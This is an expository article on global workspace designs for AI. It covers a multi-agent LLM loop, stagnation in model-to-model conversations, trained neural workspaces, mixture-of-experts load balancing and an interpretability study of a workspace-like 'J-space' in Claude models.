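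*The Brain's Router* reports a model in which one limited-capacity stage produces both delayed responses and the attentional blink, where a second signal is missed. Which one occurs can depend on whether the second signal remains available while it waits for that stage. If it does, it gets a late response, but if other items quickly replace it, it is lost. The model covers only part of the evidence on the blink, which reviewers attribute to several causes.

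Software designers face the same choice. If a security warning arrives while 20 agents are processing a broadcast about memory use, the system can queue the warning, discard it or interrupt the agents.

### Global Workspace Agents

Shang's design, Global Workspace Agents, turns the cycle into a loop of language-model calls. Each pass through the loop is a "cognitive tick" with four phases:

1. **Perceive and retrieve.** An attention agent reads the short-term memory and the current input, then names one to three things worth recalling. The system fetches matching items from a long-term store.
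2. **Think.** A generator proposes several different thoughts. A critic gives each one a score from −5 to +5 and a comment of one or two sentences.
3. **Arbitrate.** An arbiter, which Shang calls the Meta Agent, picks one thought and decides whether the system should answer now or think more.
4. **Update and articulate.** The winning thought goes into short-term memory. If the arbiter chose to answer, a response agent puts the thought into words for the user. Otherwise, the question stays open and the next tick begins.

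Each tick also includes a fixed text about the system's identity and aims, to keep a long run from drifting.

The arbiter sees the critic's scores but can overrule them. In the server example, the critic might give +4 to the finding about open connections and +3 to the suspicion about the release, with the comment that the suspicion would explain everything else. The arbiter could reasonably choose the suspicion. But its instructions are only to choose the thought that "feels most true, complete, and worth expressing", with no rule for when a lower score should win, so the arbiter can also discard a correct score for no good reason. It gives a short rationale, which would let an engineer count how often it overrules the critic and how often it is right.

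The published algorithm runs the same agents in the same order in every tick, and the critic can't start until the generator has finished. In the workspace Shang describes in the text, agents instead monitor each broadcast and activate themselves when it concerns their speciality. All the competing thoughts in the algorithm also come from one generator, so the competition is between several ideas from one module. By the markers of Tait and colleagues, the fixed order would count against the design on concurrency.

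Shang also wants the system to begin thinking without outside prompting, and supplies an opening scene in a library to start it. Yet the algorithm waits for an external trigger before the first tick and again after every answer. While the ticks run, the system accepts no new input. A warning that arrives during the second of five ticks has to wait until the system answers the previous question, much as in the refractory period, and the algorithm does not specify a queue to hold it. Five ticks take 20 model calls, plus one for the answer. If each call takes 10 seconds, the system accepts no input for three and a half minutes. The algorithm does not limit the number of ticks.

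Shang reports no quantitative evaluation, such as tests on tasks, a comparison with a single model or a trial with a component removed. It is therefore unknown whether the design improves on simpler ones.

### What a summary loses

Short-term memory grows with every winning thought, and the agents read it in every tick. If each thought takes 200 tokens and four agents read the whole memory, they read about a million tokens in total over 50 ticks. If they read only the newest thought each time, they would read 40,000.

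When its short-term memory passes a set size, Global Workspace Agents saves the history in the long-term store and replaces the short-term version with a dense summary. Shang claims that this guarantees a coherent, uninterrupted narrative, but does not measure what the summaries leave out.

Qualifications are easily lost in summaries. If the memory contains the entry "The 14:02 release may have left connections open; unverified; from the change tracker", a summary might shorten it to "The 14:02 release left connections open", which drops the doubt and the source. Neither can be recovered in the next summary, which is based on the shortened sentence. If each summary independently preserved 90% of the details in the one before, 59% would remain after five rounds and 35% after ten.

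The long-term store is only a partial safeguard. The attention agent decides what to retrieve by reading the short-term memory, so if a summary omits the possibility of a network fault, the agent is unlikely to search for it. A safer system would copy the status and source of each finding word for word and summarise only the discussion around them. The summary could also list the identifiers of the original entries so any agent could look them up.

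### Stagnation

After a broadcast, modules submit bids related to it. This is how the timeouts led the system to the faulty release, but it can also keep the system stuck on one topic. After an entry about the database, the modules search their data for related material and use what they find to produce another entry about the database. If each winner has a 95% chance of sharing its predecessor's topic, the system stays on a topic for 20 cycles on average. At 30 seconds a cycle, a network fault could go unmentioned for ten minutes.

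Researchers have studied this most directly in conversations between language models. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) let Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B reply to each other for 25 turns, starting from 50 different sentences. In 35 of the conversations, the models fell into repetition. One conversation that began with train stations at night ended in a list of local shops the speaker liked to visit. Both were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and loop more easily than the models in current agents. Each reply was limited to 50 tokens.

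Instructed models settle into characteristic styles and subjects instead of loops. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies had a style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping, over 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

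Mixing models only partly keeps their replies from becoming alike. Across 17 pairs of different models, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model had debated itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. Claude Haiku changed least, and its partners moved towards its habit of commenting on the conversation. In a workspace, one such model could shape the style of the whole team. A shared style did not always mean agreement, since Grok kept its assigned position throughout.

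*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test. Three agents talked for 1,000 rounds without a task, and the system usually sent each message to the other two. The researchers ran 15 such conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from where it began. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten. In a comparison matched for topic and length, discussions between people on Reddit covered a wider range of meaning.

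Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including mixed models, different instructions, more agents and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each filled with its own nonsense. A single model continuing its own text also levelled off, so stagnation does not require exchange between agents.

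Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put more of the blame on how agents interact. They had teams of agents write research proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas the proposals contained. Increasing team size from three agents to seven cut the number of ideas per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, which implies that the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Denser communication also made teams converge sooner, which suggests a risk for workspaces, where a broadcast reaches every module.

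The two results are compatible, because Kong and colleagues followed single conversations over time, while Chen and colleagues mostly compared separate sessions. Within a session, Chen and colleagues found that ideas could still spread out around a settled theme. Neither experiment used a workspace that selects one entry per cycle. In the 1,000-round test, the agents also had no goal and no new information. Unlike those agents, a diagnostic system that reads fresh logs has a source of change.

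### Raising the temperature when thoughts repeat

Shang's remedy for stagnation is to detect it and then raise the generator's sampling temperature, the setting that makes a language model choose less likely words more often. The system converts the latest winning thought into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the distance *d*ₖ from this vector to the centre of each cluster *k* of thoughts and calculates

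*p*ₖ = e^(−*d*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−*d*ⱼ/τ)

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*T* = *T*₀ + α e^(−β*H*)

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the thought belongs to cluster *k*, and *H* is the entropy, which is low when one cluster has nearly all the probability. *T* is the generator's temperature, which rises above its normal value *T*₀ as the entropy falls. The constants τ, α and β control the sensitivity, and Shang gives no values for them.

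The table shows the formula's results for five clusters, with *T*₀ = 0.7, α = 0.8 and β = 2. The highest possible entropy for five clusters is 1.61.

| Distances to the five centres | τ | Entropy | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The first two rows describe the same thought, which lies exactly at the centre of one cluster. The alarm barely reacts with τ = 1 and reacts almost fully with τ = 0.1. Shang takes an entropy near zero as the sign of stagnation, but with τ = 1 and five clusters the entropy cannot fall below 1.14, its value when the other four centres are at the greatest possible distance, 2.

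The main problem is that the formula measures how clearly one thought belongs to a cluster, not whether thoughts repeat, and a better τ would not fix this. Suppose the system has discussed the database for ten ticks and then produces its first clear idea about the network. If that idea is at the centre of the network cluster, its entropy is 0.002, and the alarm goes off just as the system changes the subject. The third row shows the opposite error. A thought that falls between two clusters has an entropy of 0.75 even if the system has repeated it word for word ten times, so the temperature rises only a little.

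The algorithm passes several recent thoughts to the entropy function, but Shang doesn't explain how to combine them, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose ten thoughts are spread evenly over the five clusters, each at a centre, with τ = 0.1. Averaging their ten entropies gives 0.002, which wrongly signals stagnation. Averaging their probabilities before calculating the entropy gives 1.61, which correctly signals variety. The average distance between recent thoughts is a more direct measure, because it falls to zero when they are identical, wherever the clusters are. It would still need a check on progress, because a productive line of reasoning also stays on one topic.

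Even when an alarm is correct, the system needs an effective response, and the evidence on raising the temperature is discouraging. Kong and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary by about 36 for Phi-4 and 21 for GPT-4-mini, but reduced the range of meanings.

| Model | Distance from the start of the conversation, at 0 and at 2 | Distance between separate conversations, at 0 and at 2 |
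|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

None of the temperatures tested reliably beat the default of 0.9, although with only three conversations per model and setting, the test could easily have missed a small benefit. Shang's system might do better because it would raise the temperature only briefly and its critic could reject nonsense, but that would need testing.

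Two other responses follow more directly from the experiments. When recent winners are too similar, the controller could require the next bid to cite a measurement taken since the last broadcast, which brings in information from outside the loop. It could also withhold broadcasts for a few cycles while the modules work separately. In the server example, the network monitor would then examine its own traffic data without first reading ten entries about the database.

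## Workspaces trained into neural networks

Designers hand-wrote most of the selection rules described so far. A neural network can instead learn from examples which contributions should enter the workspace and how the other modules should use them.

Training a neural network means repeatedly measuring the error in its output and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce that error. This requires a small change in a parameter to cause a small change in the output. Selecting only the module with the highest score breaks this requirement. If the winner scores 0.8, a rival's score can rise from 0.3 to 0.7 without affecting the output, so the measured error stays the same even if the rise was an improvement.

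Trained workspaces therefore usually hold a mixture of the modules' content instead of a single winner. Softmax sets each module's share of the mixture, and CTM-AI uses the same function to calculate each chunk's chance of winning. If a larger share for one module would have reduced the error, training can raise that share slightly.

### Learning what to write

The line of trained workspaces with competing modules starts with Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. Their modules are parts of one network, and each has its own state, a list of numbers. They applied the idea to several kinds of network, including transformers, the kind behind today's language models. In a transformer, each position in the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, counts as a module. Normally every position exchanges information with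 every other, which is called pairwise attention. Goyal and colleagues replaced these exchanges with a workspace of a few memory slots. Each stage of processing has four steps:

1. Each module computes a key, which describes what it has to offer, and a value, which is the content it would write.
2. Each slot computes a query from its current content. The match between the query and a module's key is that module's salience score.
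3. The *k* modules with the highest scores write to the slot. Softmax turns their scores into shares, and a gate determines how much of the slot's old content remains.
4. Every module, including those that did not write, compares a query of its own with the slots and adds a mixture of their contents to its state.

The formula for writing is

new content = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

where *Q* contains the slots' queries, *K* and *V* contain the modules' keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. In the top-*k* version, the softmax covers only the selected modules. Reading uses the same formula with the roles reversed, so the modules supply the queries and the slots supply the keys and values.

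Suppose one slot has the query (2, 1, 0, 1) and two of four modules may write. Each key has four numbers, so √*d* is 2. Each value is a single number here, but a long list in a real network.

| Module | Key | Score | Share if all write | Share if two write | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4/2 = 2 | 64% | 73% | 10 |
| B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2/2 = 1 | 24% | 27% | 4 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0/2 = 0 | 9% | 0% | −6 |
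| D | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −2/2 = −1 | 3% | 0% | 0 |

If we ignore the gate, the slot now contains 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4, or about 8.4. Suppose a second slot contains 2.0, and module C's query scores 0 against the first slot and 1 against the second. C lost the competition but still receives the broadcast, reading 27% of the first slot and 73% of the second and adding about 3.7 to its state.

Training can adjust the shares of A and B, but this write provides no training signal about whether C's or D's content would have been more useful, because neither affected the slot.

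### Gains over pairwise attention

A workspace needs far fewer comparisons than pairwise attention when there are many modules. With *n* modules and *m* slots, pairwise attention calculates *n*² scores per stage and a workspace calculates about 2*nm*. In one of Goyal and colleagues' tests, the network had to decide whether three clusters of dots in an image formed an equilateral triangle. With 256 image patches and 8 workspace slots, pairwise attention needs 65,536 scores and the workspace about 4,100. The transformer with a workspace also learned the task faster and reached higher accuracy. The task suits a bottleneck because only the few patches that contain dots matter.

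On a harder task, CATER, the measured advantage was small. The network watches a video of moving objects and predicts which of 36 grid cells contains a particular object at the end, even if another object covers it. The transformer with pairwise attention was right 70.8% of the time. With a workspace, it was right 71.3% of the time when all modules could write and 71.1% when only five could. The reported uncertainty for the two best-matched versions is 0.3 to 0.4 points, so this test alone does not establish an advantage.

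Goyal and colleagues found the largest gain when they added a workspace to a modular network called SCOFF and had it predict the paths of bouncing balls. They also varied the number of slots. The separation score in the table measures how well the network distinguishes the balls, and 1 is perfect.

| Slots | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
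| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop at ten slots as support for a limited workspace. The table supports that, but it also shows that a workspace of the wrong size can be useless or harmful. Two slots did worse than none, and ten did only slightly better than none. A designer with a new task would have to find the right number by trial.

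Two further experiments tested what makes the workspace effective. Learning slowed considerably when the researchers cleared the workspace at every layer of the network, so the stored content matters as well as the exchange of information. Performance also fell when they replaced the workspace with two rounds of pairwise attention, which let information pass through an intermediary, as a workspace does, but provide no common store.

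### Fitting a workspace to existing models

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so later designers have tried to reuse existing models. Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, replace a transformer's attention with a workspace-like bottleneck that can take over a pretrained model's parameters. Its computing time and memory grow linearly with input length, while those of pairwise attention grow quadratically. They report that it matches or outperforms the models they compared it with on language, vision and speech.

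### Whether the network uses its workspace

Good results don't show that the modules work together through the broadcast. To test whether they do, He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models in which one module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to connect the two kinds of record.

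The modules could use the workspace to produce the answer in two ways. The first module could broadcast the name of the holder, Jeff, and the second could look up Jeff's location. Or, if the first module also had access to the locations, it could look up Jeff's location itself and broadcast that for the second to pass on. Switching off the workspace would ruin the answer in both cases, so that common test cannot distinguish them.

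He and Wu instead replace the first module's message with one from a different run. In the current run, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other run, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, each possible use of the message leads to a different answer:

- "Room" means that the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that it passed on a finished answer.
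- "Hospital" means that it took Bill's name from the message and looked up his location in its own records.

The four main models answered 98% of such questions correctly. After the swap, 97.2% of 2,048 answers were of the "hospital" kind, compared with 0.4% without it. These models did combine the broadcast with their own information.

He and Wu trained two versions of one architecture. The first module could read all the records in both versions, but in one version they scrambled the second module's records during training. The version with scrambled records passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the information in all 512. Both versions answered almost every question correctly, and both failed without the workspace.

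In a third design, one module read every record and the output could draw directly on the workspace. Two such models answered every question correctly, but 2,017 of 2,048 answers remained correct when the researchers silenced the broadcast to the modules. The module that read every record had produced the answers without help from the others. A designer who wants the modules to cooperate therefore has to divide the information among them and block shortcuts to the output.

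Learned competition made little difference to accuracy. In the main models, the four modules and an empty option compete for shares of each broadcast. He and Wu also trained versions in which each of the five always received a fifth. These answered 2,001 of 2,048 questions correctly, compared with 2,006 for learned competition. Swapping a single message redirected 1,835 answers in the fixed version and 1,990 in the learned one, but swapping all three messages that the module had sent redirected 2,001 in both. Learning had concentrated the information in one message. Four modules leave little to select from, however, whereas equal shares among 200 would reduce each contribution to about half a percent.

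### The global latent workspace

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) proposed a different way to train a workspace, a few months before Goyal and colleagues' paper. The modules are networks that already work, for example one for images and one for text. Each represents its input in its own format, much as Baars's experts each use their own jargon. The system would learn to translate between these formats and a common one, which VanRullen and Kanai call the global latent workspace.

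VanRullen's group has since built it. The original networks stay frozen, so training does not change them. Each gets a small encoder that translates its format into the workspace's and a decoder that translates back. To broadcast an entry, the system decodes it for every module. Training shapes the translations by reducing four measures of error, called losses. Suppose the data contain a picture of a red triangle with the caption "a red triangle".

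| Loss | Path through the system | Target | Needs matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demi-cycle | Picture → workspace → picture | The original picture | No |
| Translation | Picture → workspace → caption | The real caption | Yes |
| Cycle | Picture → workspace → caption → workspace → picture | The original picture | No |
| Contrastive | Picture → workspace, and caption → workspace | Two similar entries, unlike those of other items | Yes |

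The demi-cycle loss keeps information from being lost in the workspace. By itself, it would allow pictures and captions to occupy separate regions, so the text decoder could not turn a picture into a caption. The cycle loss penalises a caption that drops a detail, since the colour cannot be recovered from "a triangle". But a system that captioned every red shape as blue, and turned "blue" back into red, would pass the cycle test. The translation and contrastive losses prevent this by using real pairs of pictures and captions.

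Someone has to label the data to produce matched pairs, while the other two losses can use any picture or text. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the workspace needed 5 to 10 times less labelled data than a standard system trained only on labelled examples.

### Learning which input to trust

The group then added a learned selection rule. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, combine the translated inputs *g*ᵢ into one entry

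*z* = tanh(Σ αᵢ*g*ᵢ)

where the shares αᵢ add up to 1, and tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. The system first mixes all inputs equally and computes a query from the result. It compares this query with a key from each input, and softmax turns the matches into the final shares.

The researchers trained the parts in separate stages to isolate the effect of selection. In the main tests, the workspace learned from clean data with random shares. Small classifiers then learned to answer questions from its entries, also on clean data. Finally, the researchers froze everything except the selector and corrupted some of the inputs, so any gain in this stage had to come from choosing better inputs.

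One test used simple shapes, each described by an image, a text and a list of attributes. Random noise corrupted two of the three, so an equal mixture was mostly corrupted input. The selector had 4,544 trainable parameters. Two rival systems, DynMM with 92,578 and GMU with 113,340, had all their parts trained together on the corrupted data. The selector still did better than both at most noise levels other than the one used in training.

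What the selector learned also applied to new situations. After training on one classification task, it improved performance on the others by as much as on the original. In another test, one kind of input was always corrupted during training but could be the only clean one afterwards. Choosing that input had never helped before, yet accuracy fell by less than 5%. The competing methods did much worse, even with their final classifiers retrained for the new conditions.

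Selection also helped when the inputs were not deliberately corrupted. In a test of assigning genres to films from their posters and plot summaries, the workspace scored 65.3 out of 100 with learned shares and 60.4 with random ones. The best competing result the researchers list is 63.3. Their workspace had an advantage over some competitors because it received the genre labels as a third kind of input during training, though not in the test. With a weaker pretrained network for images and text, it scored 53.5, slightly below the 54.6 of a comparable competitor.

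The CORDIS summary also reports results in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent that receives workspace entries instead of raw images can learn a task from one kind of input and perform it with another without further training, because both arrive in the same format. The group also gave agents a model that predicts the consequences of actions, so they could practise on whole imagined episodes. The summary claims that these agents outperformed DreamerV3, a leading system that also learns from imagined experience, but gives no scores. In a separate experiment, a learned selector added numbers by calling several arithmetic modules in sequence.

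### When early winners take over

Learned selection has a weakness that hand-written rules lack. A module that happens to be chosen early gets more training and improves, so the selector chooses it more often, while the neglected modules stay poor because they get so little training. Each choice looks correct at the time because the favoured module has improved. The growing weights in Cognibit cause a similar imbalance, but there a winner gains influence without getting better at its job.

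Suppose that, by chance, one of four modules starts with 40% of the work and the others with 20% each. If each module's next share is proportional to the square of its current one, the leading module's share grows to 57%, then 84%, then 99%.

Domination by a few modules is easiest to measure in mixture-of-experts networks, a common design for large language models. Such a network contains groups of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to one or a few of them. Engineers only have to count the tokens each expert receives. If nearly all of them go to a few experts, the routing has collapsed, and the other experts take up memory but contribute little.

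A mixture of experts is only partly a workspace. It has scores and a selection rule, but the router scores the experts before they produce anything, so they don't submit bids. The selected expert's result goes to later layers, but there is no common store from which the other experts in the same layer could read it and respond. The measurements therefore show how learned selection can go wrong, but not how often it does in a system with a broadcast.

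Goyal and colleagues' experiments provide weak evidence that a workspace helps prevent collapse. They trained a network with four modules to generate images of handwritten digits. With pairwise communication, one module was active for every pixel. With a workspace, one module worked on the centres of the digits and two others on different parts of the background, and the error was lower. This was a single task, and they did not test whether the effect is general.

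### Forcing a balance

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven routing to the training error. A common version is

balancing loss = α × *N* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result for four experts when each token goes to one of them.

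| Routing | Fractions *f* | Probabilities *P* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | α |
| One expert has an early lead | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.12α |
| One expert takes everything with certainty | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4α |
| One expert takes everything by a narrow margin | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.12α |

Training cannot adjust the fractions directly, because they are based on token counts, which change in jumps. It instead lowers the probabilities, most strongly for the experts with the most tokens. Engineers should also monitor the counts, because the loss in the last row is the same as for a mild early lead, even though three experts receive no tokens.

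Forcing experts to share tokens equally works against specialisation. Suppose 70% of the tokens in a batch (the group of examples processed together) are computer code, and one expert has become good at code. Perfect balance allows it only 25% of all tokens, so at least 64% of the code has to go to experts that are worse at it. Those experts then learn code too, and all the experts become more alike. But if α is too small, the penalty may not prevent collapse.

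Measuring balance over more data can reduce this problem. A single document may consist entirely of code, but across thousands of documents code might make up a quarter of the tokens. The code expert could then process all of it without exceeding its share. In January 2025, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team proposed measuring balance over these larger batches and found that the experts specialised more clearly.

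Another method balances the use of experts without changing the training error. The system adds a correction to each expert's score, lowering the correction when the expert is overused and raising it when the expert is underused. Suppose a token scores 0.60 for the code expert and 0.50 for another, and the corrections are −0.08 and +0.05. The corrected scores are 0.52 and 0.55, so the system chooses the second expert. The corrections affect only the choice, and the original scores still determine how much the chosen experts contribute to the output. DeepSeek used this method for its V3 model, released in December 2024. It avoids a penalty that competes with the main goal of training, but it still moves some tokens away from the expert that suits them best.

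Trained workspaces can avoid collapse in two further ways. He and Wu tested equal shares, which cannot collapse because they are not learned, but which would dilute each module's contribution in a large group. In Bertin-Johannet and colleagues' main procedure, the modules are trained and frozen before the selector starts to learn, so being chosen cannot make a module better and therefore more likely to be chosen again. But frozen modules cannot adapt to each other. If the image network doesn't represent a detail that the other modules need, training the selector will not add it.

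## The workspace-like structure found in large language models

In all of these trained networks, a designer built the workspace and training only taught the modules to use it. An ordinary large language model has no built-in workspace, but in July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something like one in Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word. Claude uses these patterns when it reports on its own state or reasons in several steps, while most of its routine processing bypasses them. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless another model is named.

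### A store that every layer shares

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, in a series of stages called layers. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer calculates an update from this list and adds it to the list. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

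The residual stream is a shared store that every layer adds its result to, so by design there is no competition for entry. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller part of its contents that behaves like a workspace. People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers searched for patterns that enable the model to say a particular word, now or later.

### The Jacobian lens

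A small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same position and at every later one. The effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change. A table called the Jacobian matrix records how much each number at the final layer changes in response to a small change in each number at the earlier layer.

For a single text, this matrix mixes a pattern's general link to a word with the model's use of the pattern in that text. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in each of four texts. One text is a question about the number of legs, and there it also raises the score of "8" by 0.8. It has no effect on "8" in the other three. From the question alone, the pattern would seem to represent "8". Averaged over all four texts, the effect is 0.4 on "spider" and only 0.2 on "8".

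The Jacobian lens applies this averaging to 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For layer *l*, the averaged matrix is

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and E is the average over texts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read a state *h*, the lens skips the remaining layers and calculates

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

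where *W* is the unembedding matrix and norm rescales the list. The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the top of it.

The Jacobian lens's averaged matrix can reveal intermediate steps that two older methods often miss. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, as if the later layers changed nothing, and mostly produces noise in the earlier layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens shows "red" from the start of that range.

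### From word directions to the J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than numbers in a residual stream state, so some combination of directions can usually reproduce any state. Similarly, with three arrows 120 degrees apart on a flat surface, adding two neighbouring arrows in the right amounts can reach any point, while using one arrow at a time reaches only the points along three lines.

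Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states formed by adding together a few word directions (usually no more than 25) in positive amounts. A state's J-space part is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the part outside the J-space.

The researchers acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. The vocabulary also restricts the method, because a concept without a single-token name has no direction of its own. "Blackmail", for example, shows up only as "black". The readout also lists active words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together with no indication of which belongs to which.

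### Holding one thing in mind while writing another

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" at the top across a range of layers, along with "fruit" and "thinking". In another run, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither task showed up in the copied text.

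Across many such trials, the target concept appeared in a substantial share of trials with an instruction and almost never without one. An instruction to ignore the concept also made it appear, though less often. Just mentioning the concept could have nearly as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it, so the experiment shows less deliberate control than the citrus example suggests.

### Swapping one concept for another

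A readout might only reflect computation that happens elsewhere. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly a state points in the direction of each of two words, then swapped the two values and left the rest of the state unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. When they swapped "spider" and "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

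On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that later layers used the concept to work out the answer, rather than that the swap changed the answer directly, which could have happened if the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8".

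Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the state. The researchers derived a pattern for each concept without using the lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, and swapped each part separately. For the results in the last column of the table, they also held the concept's J-space content fixed so that later layers could not restore the concept there.

| Task and measure of success | Word direction | J-space part | Part outside | Part outside, J-space held fixed |
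|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has chosen; new item among the top five answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question; new answer comes first | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the patterns used for the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it had most of the effect on the answers.

The closest test of a broadcast is to check whether several computations read the same entry. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If each kind of question relied on a separately coded copy of the country, a single edit would not have changed all three answers.

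The swap worked best with countries. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, it succeeded 76 times, or 40%, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially number words, that the lens had barely detected before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

### What still works without it

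Some abilities use the same information without reading it from the J-space. The researchers showed the model eight passages and, in the J-space, swapped the name of each passage's language for another. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model named the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

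Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right place, yet no character count appeared in the J-space. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each position, over a band of layers. They spared the directions for words that the intact model was likely to produce next, since removing those would have damaged the output directly. The table gives the results for 14 tasks.

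| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step questions, analogies, trivia questions, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
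| Depends on the method | School mathematics, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps |

The mathematics result makes sense if written steps hold the intermediate results in place of the J-space. The rest of the table is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space. But suppressing it reduced performance on the trivia questions and not on the multiple-choice questions. All the tasks in the first row let the model choose between options or copy from a text, whereas those in the second row require it to produce the answer itself. The suppression may therefore have affected word production as well as reasoning.

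The language experiment is better evidence for a division between flexible and routine processing. The swap changed the model's one-word answer naming the language but left intact its ability to continue the passage, which requires producing many words. Still, Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest provisionally defining "automatic" processing as processing that doesn't need the J-space, but this would make the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space true by definition.

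### Where it is and how much it holds

The lens gives meaningful readouts only in the workspace-like range, which runs from about 38 to 92 when the layers are renumbered from 0 to 100. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers just show the next token. Within the range, the same concept tends to stay at the top of the readout from one token to the next. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

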